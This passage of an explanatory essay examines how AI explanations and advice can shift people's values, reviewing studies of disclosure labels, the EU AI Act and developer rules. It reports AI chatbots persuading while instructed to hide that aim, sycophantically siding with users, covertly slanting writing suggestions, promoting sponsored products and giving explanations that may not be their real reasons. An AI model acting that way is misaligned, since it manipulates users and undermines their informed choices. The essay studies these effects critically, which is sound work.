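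### Contesting decisions and planning ahead

Explanations have a different use when an institution makes the decision. Suppose the council uses the care-planning system to decide who gets funding for home care, and it turns the woman down. She already knows what she wants, and now has to defend it.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations in such cases because they need them for what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is a group of abilities to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. The woman would exercise them in three ways:

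- **Accountability:** she learns that the council counted two falls, one of which belongs in another patient's file, and gets the record corrected.
- **Planning:** she learns that the council funds home care for people who have a fall alarm, and buys one before she reapplies.
- **Representation:** she learns that the rules give no weight to a person's wish to stay at home, and asks the council to change them.

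Vredenburgh gives the real example of a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. The city used the results to help decide which teachers to dismiss, and teachers couldn't find anyone who could explain why they had lost their jobs.

Vredenburgh's argument applies to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, where officials have power over others and often don't know what those people value. She holds that a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and not be too burdensome. She concludes that people should be able to demand causal explanations of what produces decisions and normative explanations of the reasons in favour of them. Experts would help provide these explanations free of charge.

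This doesn't give the woman a right to an explanation from every chatbot she consults, since she can ignore a chatbot's advice. It shows, though, how an explanation can protect a value without changing it. But planning around an institution's rules can also change what people value. If the council rewards caution, she may become more cautious to qualify for funding and eventually see caution as her own priority.

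Whether institutions owe people explanations is disputed. *No right to an explanation* argues that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation. If explanations work, they could still be useful to people who have no right to them.

### The case against explainability

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that AI explanations help people form and correct their values. They identify four purposes behind the legal requirement that officials give reasons, and argue that explanations of AI decisions fail at two of them: improving the decision and giving people a fair chance to challenge it. They argue that such explanations may also be unable to achieve the third, respecting the people involved as autonomous agents, but are very good at the fourth, strengthening the decision-maker's authority.

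Giving reasons improves a judge's decision partly because she knows that others will read them, so she takes more care and worries about her reputation and an appeal. None of this applies to a prediction system, and in 2023 its explanation usually came from a separate tool that had no effect on the prediction. The last point is weaker for models that reason in writing, since Zaman and Srivastava found that altering the reasoning can change the answer. But the model isn't answerable to anyone, so any pressure to be careful has to act on the people who build and use it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that such an effect is possible but expect it to be small.

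Their argument about challenging decisions is more directly relevant to Vredenburgh's. Methods such as LIME and SHAP indicate only roughly what produced an output, and most people would need an expert to interpret the results. Vredenburgh's free experts could help, but only if the results are reliable. The organisation supplying the explanation may also prefer to keep it vague or misleading, because the person asking usually wants to overturn its decision. If the council tells the woman that its decision was based on her falls when it was really based on her postcode, she could spend months correcting her medical record and get the same result.

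The argument about authority is the most worrying for people's values. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a survey of hundreds of papers, which found that work on making systems transparent had levelled off or declined while work on increasing trust and persuasiveness had grown. They therefore think a right to explanation could sometimes do more harm than good.

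The paper doesn't show that people would be better off without explanations, and it acknowledges that it offers no alternative. The woman can't correct a false record she has never heard about. The paper's criticism does show that people need a faithful explanation to contest a decision, although an unfaithful one can persuade them just as well. *Lost in Translation*, a later article by Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, separates the purposes of reason-giving by who benefits. This makes it easier to see that an explanation could fail to improve the official's decision and still help the woman fight it.

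### An adviser that starts from the user's values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu (2018) propose an AI system that would help people make their own moral decisions. They model it on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial and consistent. The system would have some of these qualities but take its moral standards from the user.

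The woman would tell the adviser how much weight she gives to independence and to safety. If the adviser found that falls would probably reduce her independence at home more than she had assumed, it could recommend a move without questioning her priorities. It could also point out that she gives safety far more weight when advising her friends.

This seems to respect her autonomy, but it assumes she has settled values to report. If she has never weighed independence against safety, the adviser's questions may lead her to invent a figure, which the adviser then treats as her standard. Taking her values as given could also preserve values she would do better to revise. An adviser that accepted the man's complete lack of concern for his carer's sleep would just help him get what he wanted.

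Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) object that such an adviser leaves the user too passive. She supplies her values at the beginning and accepts or rejects a verdict at the end, so her decisions may become more consistent without her getting better at making them. Hills's account supports the objection, since the adviser would exercise on her behalf the abilities that make up moral understanding. The adviser could also give its reasons, but she would then have to assess them like any others.

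### An adviser that asks questions

Lara and Deckers propose a different system in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. The system would ask the user for her reasons, clarify her concepts, supply relevant facts and point out faults in her logic, but leave the conclusion to her. If the woman said she wanted to stay independent, it might ask what she would most hate to lose. She could discover that she cares about choosing her own mealtimes and seeing her neighbours, and that one of the residential homes would allow both.

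The Socratic assistant has some clear advantages. The user practises giving reasons, her values can change during the conversation instead of being fixed at the start, and the assistant gives her no verdict to defer to.

But questions can steer people too. "What would a broken hip do to your daughter?" and "What would you miss about your garden?" are both fair questions, but a system that asked only one of them would be as one-sided as a system that listed facts selectively. People who reach a conclusion through questions may also be more confident that it is their own. Teng's chatbot was instructed only to raise considerations, yet it still shifted people's moral judgements, so an adviser can influence people without telling them what to conclude.

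The assistant can't be completely neutral either, because it needs some idea of which of the user's views are doubtful to decide which to challenge. If it questions the man's indifference to his carer but not the woman's love of independence, it has already made a moral judgement. Most people would welcome that judgement, but it would be harder to spot in a series of questions than in an open recommendation. Questions also take time and effort, and someone who has to choose a care home by Friday may reasonably want advice instead.

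### Questions compared with statements

One experiment gives some support for asking instead of telling. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements about socially divisive topics were logically valid. They compared no AI feedback, an explanation that stated what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and the same kind of information framed as a question.

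For example, someone might argue that because a friend fell at home, everyone who lives alone will fall. An explanation would be that one case doesn't support a conclusion about everyone. The question version would be "If one person fell, does it follow that everyone will?", which leaves the reader to draw the conclusion herself.

People were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements when they got questions than when they got explanations or no feedback. This was true even though the explanations came from a system that was always correct, so people could have done well simply by believing it.

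Because the AI was never wrong, its questions always pointed towards the right answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would resist a question that pointed the wrong way. Danry's later study found that deceptive explanations mislead people, but those explanations were statements rather than questions. Repeating the experiment with an AI that sometimes makes mistakes would help to settle whether questions make people think for themselves or just lead them more effectively.

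Whether an inference is logically valid also has a correct answer. Questions of this kind could help the woman notice a bad inference about falls, which might matter a great deal to her decision. They can't make her more accurate about how much independence is worth, so researchers would need another way to tell whether the questions had helped.

### An AI's portrait of people's values

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell help from influence. Participants chatted about their daily lives with a chatbot called Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages. Day's instructions didn't mention values. Participants also filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values, and an AI answered the same questions on their behalf using only the chats. In a long interview, they compared the results and read the AI's reasoning for each answer. Of the 20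 participants, 13 came away convinced that AI can understand human values.

The figure of 13 counts the people who held this opinion at the end, not those the study had persuaded. The opinion is also about AI, so someone could share it without having learned anything about their own values. The participants were in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks.

The AI exactly matched participants' own answers only 30.1% of the time. It came within one point 63.6% of the time, but random guesses on a six-point scale would do so between a third and half of the time.

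Participants also compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the one based on their own questionnaire, and five preferred the AI's. They had also been selective about descriptions of themselves in an earlier task, when they rated replies written in their voice by several AI personas. They gave high ratings to the persona based on their chats and low ones to a persona with the opposite values.

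The AI's reasons had a more mixed effect, as these cases show:

- One woman found that she had misread some of the questions and that the AI had interpreted them correctly.
- Another rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the AI gave it 2. She decided that she did care about nature but wasn't doing much for it.
- A man gave the importance of a secure and stable country 5, while the AI gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. He responded, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

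The first case is a correction, since anyone can check what a question asks. The second looks like self-knowledge. The AI's score was arguably wrong, but it prompted her to draw a distinction she could support from her own life.

The third case looks more like someone accepting the AI's description of him. His silence in casual chats was poor evidence about his values, since Schwartz, whose questionnaire the study used, points out that people seldom have their values in mind day to day. Yun and colleagues treat the case as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. He could have been right about himself, but the AI had given him little reason to think so. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* adds that several participants noticed this bias in themselves even while it was happening.

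The reasoning may have been harder to resist because the AI wrote it in the first person, as if the participant were explaining herself, and often used details from her own chats. Some people still pushed back. One man laughed when the AI took his cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. A woman who had joked about being embarrassed to exist rejected the AI's conclusion that avoiding shame was extremely important to her. The errors people caught tended to rest on a detail they remembered differently, and they had less basis for disputing an inference from something they had never said.

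A profile of someone's values can also be useful to others. Yang and colleagues needed to know people's criteria before they could adjust explanations to match them, and casual chats might supply similar information. Yun and colleagues warn that a system could use its apparent understanding of a person to steer her, and 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies building value profiles.

### Whether the benefits last

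There is little evidence that the benefits last. Of the opinions Yun and colleagues measured, the one that changed most was how helpful participants thought chatbots were for understanding their own thoughts and feelings, which rose by about half a standard deviation. That is encouraging, but the man who accepted an inference drawn from his own silence could also have felt helped. Danry's experiment measured how well people judged statements while they could see the AI's questions, so it doesn't show whether they would reason better without the AI.

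Lyu's and Teng's teams returned to people two weeks later, but a lasting move in the direction the chatbot favoured could mean either that people understood the issue better or that the chatbot had steered them. To tell whether people benefited, researchers would have to ask for their reasons as well as their ratings, on cases the chatbot had never discussed. The explanation has probably taught the man something if, a month later, he still leaves his carer alone on her day off and can say why. If he has only stopped ringing at night, he may just be following an instruction.

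## What disclosure achieves and what the rules require

Even a well-meant explanation can steer people without their noticing, so an obvious safeguard is to tell them about the influence. Disclosure is easy and doesn't make the system less useful. But a provider could tell the woman choosing her care any of five facts about her system, and each would let her do something different.

| What the provider discloses | What the woman could do with it |
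|---|---|
| She is talking to an AI | Stop assuming that a nurse or a care manager wrote the advice |
| It leans towards safety | Look elsewhere for the case for independence |
| It tailored its reasons to her | Ask for the explanation that everyone else gets |
| Its owner runs residential homes, or trained it on satisfaction ratings | Treat it as a salesman, or use another system |
| Its explanation may not be its real reason | Judge the argument on its merits, and see whether the advice changes when she leaves out her doctor's opinion |

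Experiments on disclosure have mostly measured opinions and purchases, not value weights, so they are only indirect evidence about how well disclosure would protect her values.

### That it is an AI

Telling people they are talking to an AI seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot had no label, and by 13.1 points when it had a prominent one. The analysis rules out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

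Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it. But at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot.

Labels can also fail when they tell people something new. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy, attributed to an AI model, a human expert or no one. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive the message was.

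The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an exception. In one study, people were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but not when they did. Perhaps the source matters more when people have to rely on someone's expertise than when they can assess an argument themselves.

### Which way it leans

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues on deliberately slanted AI writing assistants, with 2,582 participants in total. They build on the social media experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design of the new experiments.

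In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 as they typed, all favouring such tests, and could insert them by pressing a key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Compared with writing unaided, the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who never accepted a suggestion.

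In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. The opinions of people who wrote with a slanted assistant, now based on GPT-4, shifted towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone didn't. Some participants learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned immediately afterwards. Neither disclosure reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, the senior author, also told Scientific American for *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

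The assistant's influence is well established, because the first experiment compared the assistant with unaided writing and the second also tracked individuals over time. It is a little less certain that the warnings failed, because the researchers divided 1,097 people among at least four groups and could have missed a modest benefit. They also measured only short-term changes in opinions about policy.

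Most participants hadn't noticed the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". But telling people about the bias didn't help, so their failure to notice it can't be the whole problem.

Williams-Ceci suggests three possible mechanisms: people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the assistant's arguments easier to recall afterwards. A warning doesn't clearly interrupt any of these. If the woman writes to her daughter with an assistant that keeps suggesting sentences about safety, she may spend half an hour thinking about falls even if she knows the assistant is biased.

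DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that warning people about a system's political leanings made it less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, and instructed ChatGPT to change their minds without saying anything untrue. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. This warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 23%, or by 28% when it also linked OpenAI's chief executive to that party. A message that mentioned bias without saying which party it favoured, and added that AI companies try to correct it, had significantly less effect than either warning.

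The warnings reduced the influence on people, but by the economists' standard that influence was correcting their mistakes. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34.4% completely abandoned it when given no warning, compared with 22.1% when given the stronger warning. Similarly, if the woman hears that her system favours safety, she may dismiss a true and important statistic about falls.

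A system can also favour whatever its user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less. The warnings didn't significantly change how right people thought they were, or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

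The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast than its results show. The strongest warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would matter. The results rule out that the strongest warning made people more willing to repair the relationship by that much, but not that it reduced their belief that they were in the right by that much.

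### That it tailored its reasons

Yang's participants overwhelmingly wanted to know when an explanation had been adjusted to match them, but knowing might not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-ups on political advertisements in three studies with 666, 432 and 669 people. Some advertisements matched the reader's personality, and half of those came with a pop-up warning of possible targeting. People rated the matching advertisements as more persuasive than the others, and the pop-ups made no meaningful difference. Each study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a 5% reduction.

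Tailoring can also use information that people don't know they are providing. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data than when it didn't. After they knew, the difference was 0.33 points.

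But the researchers found no evidence that disclosure reduced how much opinions actually moved. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings. The chatbot also received the body data together with an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so it is hard to know how much the data themselves contributed.

A notice about tailoring is most useful if the user can switch the tailoring off. The woman can't work out from the notice alone which reasons she would otherwise have heard.

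### What it was trained or paid to achieve

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions. The instructions specified which policy to support, how to argue for it, and that the chatbot should not reveal it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. These participants also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

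This is one of the clearest successes for disclosure, but it may not carry over to ordinary explanations. The notice revealed an order to conceal something, which would put most people on their guard. A truthful notice about the woman's system might say that its developers trained it to give answers that users rate highly, which she could easily find reassuring.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a general warning can work too. The warning was that language models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Warning people beforehand reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by an estimated 48%. In the second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot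 would take added no significant protection. Trust in generative AI as a whole didn't fall significantly.

The 48% figure is uncertain. The warnings reduced the shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and the average shift without a warning was about 8.4 points, which would suggest a reduction of about a quarter. This is only a rough check because the two averages weight the studies differently. The paper also hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

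Disclosure had less effect when the aim was commercial. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a selection in which a fifth of the books were sponsored. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books without disclosing the sponsorship, 61.2% of people chose one. When people knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books were labelled "Sponsored", 55.5% did.

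That difference wasn't statistically significant, though the true difference could be larger. Disclosure might have removed up to about 30% of the chatbot's effect (the amount above the 20% expected by chance), judging from the published margins of error. Even that would be much less than the halving that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found.

### That its explanation may not be its real reason

None of these experiments tested a warning that a system's explanation might be unfaithful. Such a warning would need careful wording, because it applies to explanations in general and gives little information about any particular one. Young notes earlier work showing that the influence of a model's written reasoning on its answer varies considerably from task to task. The woman would know that the explanation she received might be unfaithful, but not whether it was.

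Research on similar warnings isn't encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with AI advice. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and a less direct way of giving the answer all reduced overreliance in some conditions. But these measures generally didn't help people rely on the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, and some people became more confident after misjudging whether to rely on it.

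The woman could still use this disclosure without knowing whether the explanation is faithful. She could ask what the explanation leaves out and stop treating the system's agreement with her doctor as a second opinion.

### How much to correct

People who are warned about a bias learn that they should correct their judgement, but rarely by how much. Suppose the woman first gave independence a weight of 0.6 and has gradually moved to 0.4. She no longer remembers exactly where she started, and she learns that her system leans towards safety.

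If she adds back 0.05, her weight becomes 0.45 and residential care still scores higher, 6.30 to 6.25. If she adds back 0.1, home care scores higher, 6.5 to 6.0. The right correction also depends on why her weight changed. Some of the shift may have come from learning that her daughter sleeps badly, and she wouldn't want to undo that part. She learns the direction of the error from the warning, but not its size or which of her reasons to keep.

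She may also decide that no correction is needed. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often accept that others are prone to a bias but doubt that they are too. They also say that a label may give people a false sense that they understand the system. Sycophancy, they add, may work by making people feel understood, and their warnings didn't change that feeling.

Where warnings worked, people were in a live conversation with a system that was making a case, and the warning gave them a reason to argue with it. In the studies by DiGiuseppe and Robison and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, they did argue more. The writing assistant wasn't openly making a case, and the sycophantic chatbot agreed with its users, so users had less to argue against. The e-book buyers could have challenged the chatbot's praise but had little reason to, since a sponsored book might still be good.

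This pattern emerged only after the results were in, and the studies differed in many other ways. If it holds, explanations fall somewhere in between, because they contain claims that the woman could dispute but don't look like an attempt to persuade her.

### What disclosure is still good for

Disclosure can matter even when it doesn't reduce an influence. It lets the woman decide whether she is willing to be influenced in that way, and she may reasonably refuse to have her heart rate monitored for persuasion, whether or not it works. Disclosure after she has made a choice can also help her decide whether to stand by it. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted sponsored books, the share of Salvi's participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points when they learned which books were sponsored. About a third had kept their book before the disclosure,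 so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds, and the rest could say they still wanted the book.

*Risk and Exposure of XAI in Persuasion and Argumentation* (Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi) argues that manipulation can be just as harmful when someone has declared the risk, so informed consent and transparency are inadequate protection. The woman can't give well-informed consent to an influence whose strength she can't estimate. For the same reason, a provider shouldn't be able to excuse a slanted system by pointing to a label.

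Disclosure can also help people choose between systems. Ibrahim's warnings made people slightly less likely to say they would return to the sycophantic chatbot. If providers publish what they reward, the woman's daughter or a consumer organisation could compare care-planning systems before anyone uses them. That is easier than resisting one system's influence in every conversation.

Disclosure can still help hold companies and campaigns accountable. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, outsiders currently have little insight into how companies configure their assistants or what the combined effects are. If a system's aims were stated publicly, auditors could check the system against them. But as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, such a statement depends on what the company reports,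 so it needs to be binding and open to audit.

### What EU law requires

To protect people from influence that labels don't reduce, rules have to do more than require labels. The European Union's AI Act may contain such rules, and the woman's case is a way to test them.

Suppose her system keeps giving her accurate but one-sided facts about falls for months. It learned to do this from users' ratings, and nobody intended it. Each conversation lowers the weight she gives independence by about 0.02, until she moves into residential care, content with her new priorities.

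| Provision | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulative techniques | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86 | Explaining certain decisions about individuals | 2 August 2026 in the original Act, but the main duties for the systems concerned start on 2 December 2027 |

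The later date comes from an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law postpones the duties for high-risk systems and bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. Those bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026) and do not concern persuasion.

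Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system only if four conditions are met together:

- It uses techniques that work below a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They cause someone to take a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have taken.
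- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The woman's case meets the third condition. It may also meet the second, because she lacked facts that mattered to her decision, and the wording covers effects as well as aims. The first condition is much harder to meet, because she read every sentence consciously, every sentence was true, and nobody chose the technique on purpose. A lawyer might argue that a company acts purposefully if it knows that training on ratings produces one-sided explanations and continues anyway, but the company in this example didn't know.

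The harm threshold is also hard to reach. The Act's introductory text recognises that harm can accumulate over time, which helps in cases of slow influence. But the woman is safer than before and says she is content. She may have lost something important, but whether that loss counts as harm depends on which of her value weights a court uses. Harm would be much easier to show if a fabricated statistic had frightened her into selling her house cheaply.

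Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It took effect on schedule despite the amendments, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out. The woman already knows that her system is an AI, so this requirement doesn't help her. The article doesn't require the provider to tell her which views the system favors or what its developers rewarded in training.

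Another part of Article 50 requires organisations that use a system to infer people's emotions from biometric data to tell those people. This could cover a headset like the one in Wei's experiment, but not a system that tailors its reasons to what the woman has written. EU rules on political advertising go further, requiring advertisers to name the sponsor and, when they use personal data for targeting, to explain the main criteria. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the rules as a model for chatbots because of these requirements.

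Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on certain high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

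Article 86 could help her if a public authority in the EU used such a system to refuse her funding for home care, since the Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about access to essential public services. It is uncertain whether she could rely on this right before December 2027, because it is separate from the postponed duties but covers only high-risk systems. The right doesn't apply to the slow shift, where no organisation made a decision about her and she already had too many explanations.

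The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A slight slant towards safety in an AI's explanations could affect a large population, but it isn't strategic or aimed at anyone.

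### What developers require of themselves

Developers' own rules come closer to covering the woman's case, though they are much harder for her to enforce. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude not to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It also tells Claude to protect users' epistemic autonomy by offering balanced perspectives where relevant and encouraging independent thinking. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

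By that standard, the one-sided facts about falls are a failure, even though each is accurate. But the constitution describes how Claude should try to behave, and a model can have a slant that neither it nor its developer has noticed. One of the constitution's tests for manipulation is whether Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. That test works for deliberate tricks, but not for a system that sincerely believes it is just giving useful safety information, because it would have no reason to be uncomfortable.

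The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit its models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. They list selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering, which fits the woman's explanations well. But a habit left over from training may not count as an agenda. The Model Spec also requires models to take an objective point of view by default. This rule is more useful here because it applies to the answer whatever caused the slant.

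Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is meant to prevent severe harm on a large scale. Its September 2025 version added a threshold for models with manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to cause such harm by systematically changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A model could stay far below that threshold and still give the woman one-sided facts every day.

Most of these rules apply only where there is a technique, a purpose or a severe harm, and a slow shift in what someone values may involve none of them. But if the rules dropped those conditions and banned any accurate but one-sided explanation that changes someone's priorities, they would also ban a great deal of honest advice, including a doctor's warning to a patient who has just fallen twice.

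A duty to look for slants would be easier to justify. The company can't see a change of 0.02 in any one conversation, but it could compare thousands of explanations and find that its system mentions falls far more often than neighbours or gardens. If it then left the system as it was, it could no longer call the slant unintended.

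## Designing and testing explanations that inform without steering

If a company finds that its system mentions falls far more often than gardens, it has to decide what to write instead and how to tell whether the new explanations are better. Several designs look promising, though most of the evidence for them comes from tasks that have correct answers.

### Rewriting one explanation

Suppose the care-planning system tells the woman, "Residential care is best because safety matters most." The sentence combines a comparison of two kinds of care with a claim about her priorities. A developer can separate them by stating the recommendation conditionally:

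"Home care scores higher if independence counts for more than about 45 percent of your decision, and residential care scores higher if it counts for less."

The 45 percent is the weight of 5/11 at which the two options tie.

The new sentence shows that the recommendation depends on a weight, which the old explanation had assumed for her. She can see that her weight of 0.6 falls on the home-care side with some room to spare. She can also check the sum, so the sentence is useful even if the system reached its recommendation some other way.

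But she can't tell from the sentence where the scores came from or who chose the criteria, and both affect the tipping point.

| What changes | Weight on independence above which home care wins |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| A fall alarm raises home care's safety from 4 to 6 | 0.33 |
| Home care's independence is 6, not 9 | 0.63 |
| Residential care's independence is 5, not 3 | 0.56 |
| Company counts for a fifth of the decision (home 8, residential 4) | 0.36 of the remaining weight |

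With her weight of 0.6, she would move only if home care's independence score were 6. A provider that wanted her to move could therefore lower that score while keeping the fair-sounding sentence. It could also leave out company as a factor, so that her neighbours don't count towards the total.

She also needs to know what 0 and 10 stand for on the scale, because "45 percent" has no clear meaning otherwise. The system could avoid percentages by asking whether losing her own kitchen and front door would matter more to her than having someone nearby to call on at night. It should also show where each score comes from, and let her change the scores and add criteria.

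All this gives her more to read, and it won't suit someone who refuses to trade independence for safety at all. The 45 percent figure might also anchor her judgment, leading her to settle on "about half" because the system displayed a number near it. Direct evidence on conditional recommendations is scarce, so a developer would have to test for this.

The system could also show the weights behind its original recommendation. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 149 people in India and the United States. On average, people who saw a chart of the AI's supposed values let it write a 20% smaller share of their essays. But most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on those values, so the chart seems to have made people more cautious in general, which is less useful than helping them correct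 for a particular slant.

### Giving the best case for the other option

A conditional sentence shows the woman the point at which the better choice changes, but it doesn't help her decide how much to value independence. For that, she needs good arguments on both sides. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a design called evaluative AI, in which the user picks a possibility to examine and the system supplies the evidence for and against it, without having to recommend anything. The woman could ask about staying at home, then about moving, and get the best case for each.

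Tests of this idea have given mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version based on the weight of evidence, a measure of how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. People made more accurate decisions with this version than with a recommendation or an explanation alone, and they relied less on the AI. They were, however, slightly more likely to under-rely on the AI than people given a recommendation. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that showing people evidence for and against didn't improve their decisions. It made them slower, and many looked at the evidence only superficially.

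The measure that Le and colleagues used also covers only part of the woman's problem. A recent fall can make another fall more probable, but no fact makes "safety should come first" more probable in the same measurable way. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests building such systems on computational argumentation, which formally represents arguments and the relations between them. This approach could handle arguments about values as well as facts, but the 2026 work is a position paper that sets out a long-term research agenda.

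The main drawback of presenting both sides is that it takes decision-makers more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that they may prefer a simple recommendation. A developer could reduce this effort by presenting the other side only when it is most needed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving reasons why the AI might be wrong when a user's trust is high.

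A system that favours safety may also write a weak case for staying at home. Developers could guard against this by asking people who chose to stay at home whether they recognise their own reasons in that case.

### Asking for the user's view first

The woman could also write down her own weights before the system tells her anything. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they make a decision so that they have to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of it with AI advice. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

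When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw ordinary explanations followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a cognitive forcing design. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. The three forms of forcing also did not differ significantly from one another, so the study is not evidence that asking for the user's answer first works better than the other two.

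Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they trusted these designs less and were less keen to use them often, but the differences were small and not significant. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. They note that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could arise within any design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its bad advice.

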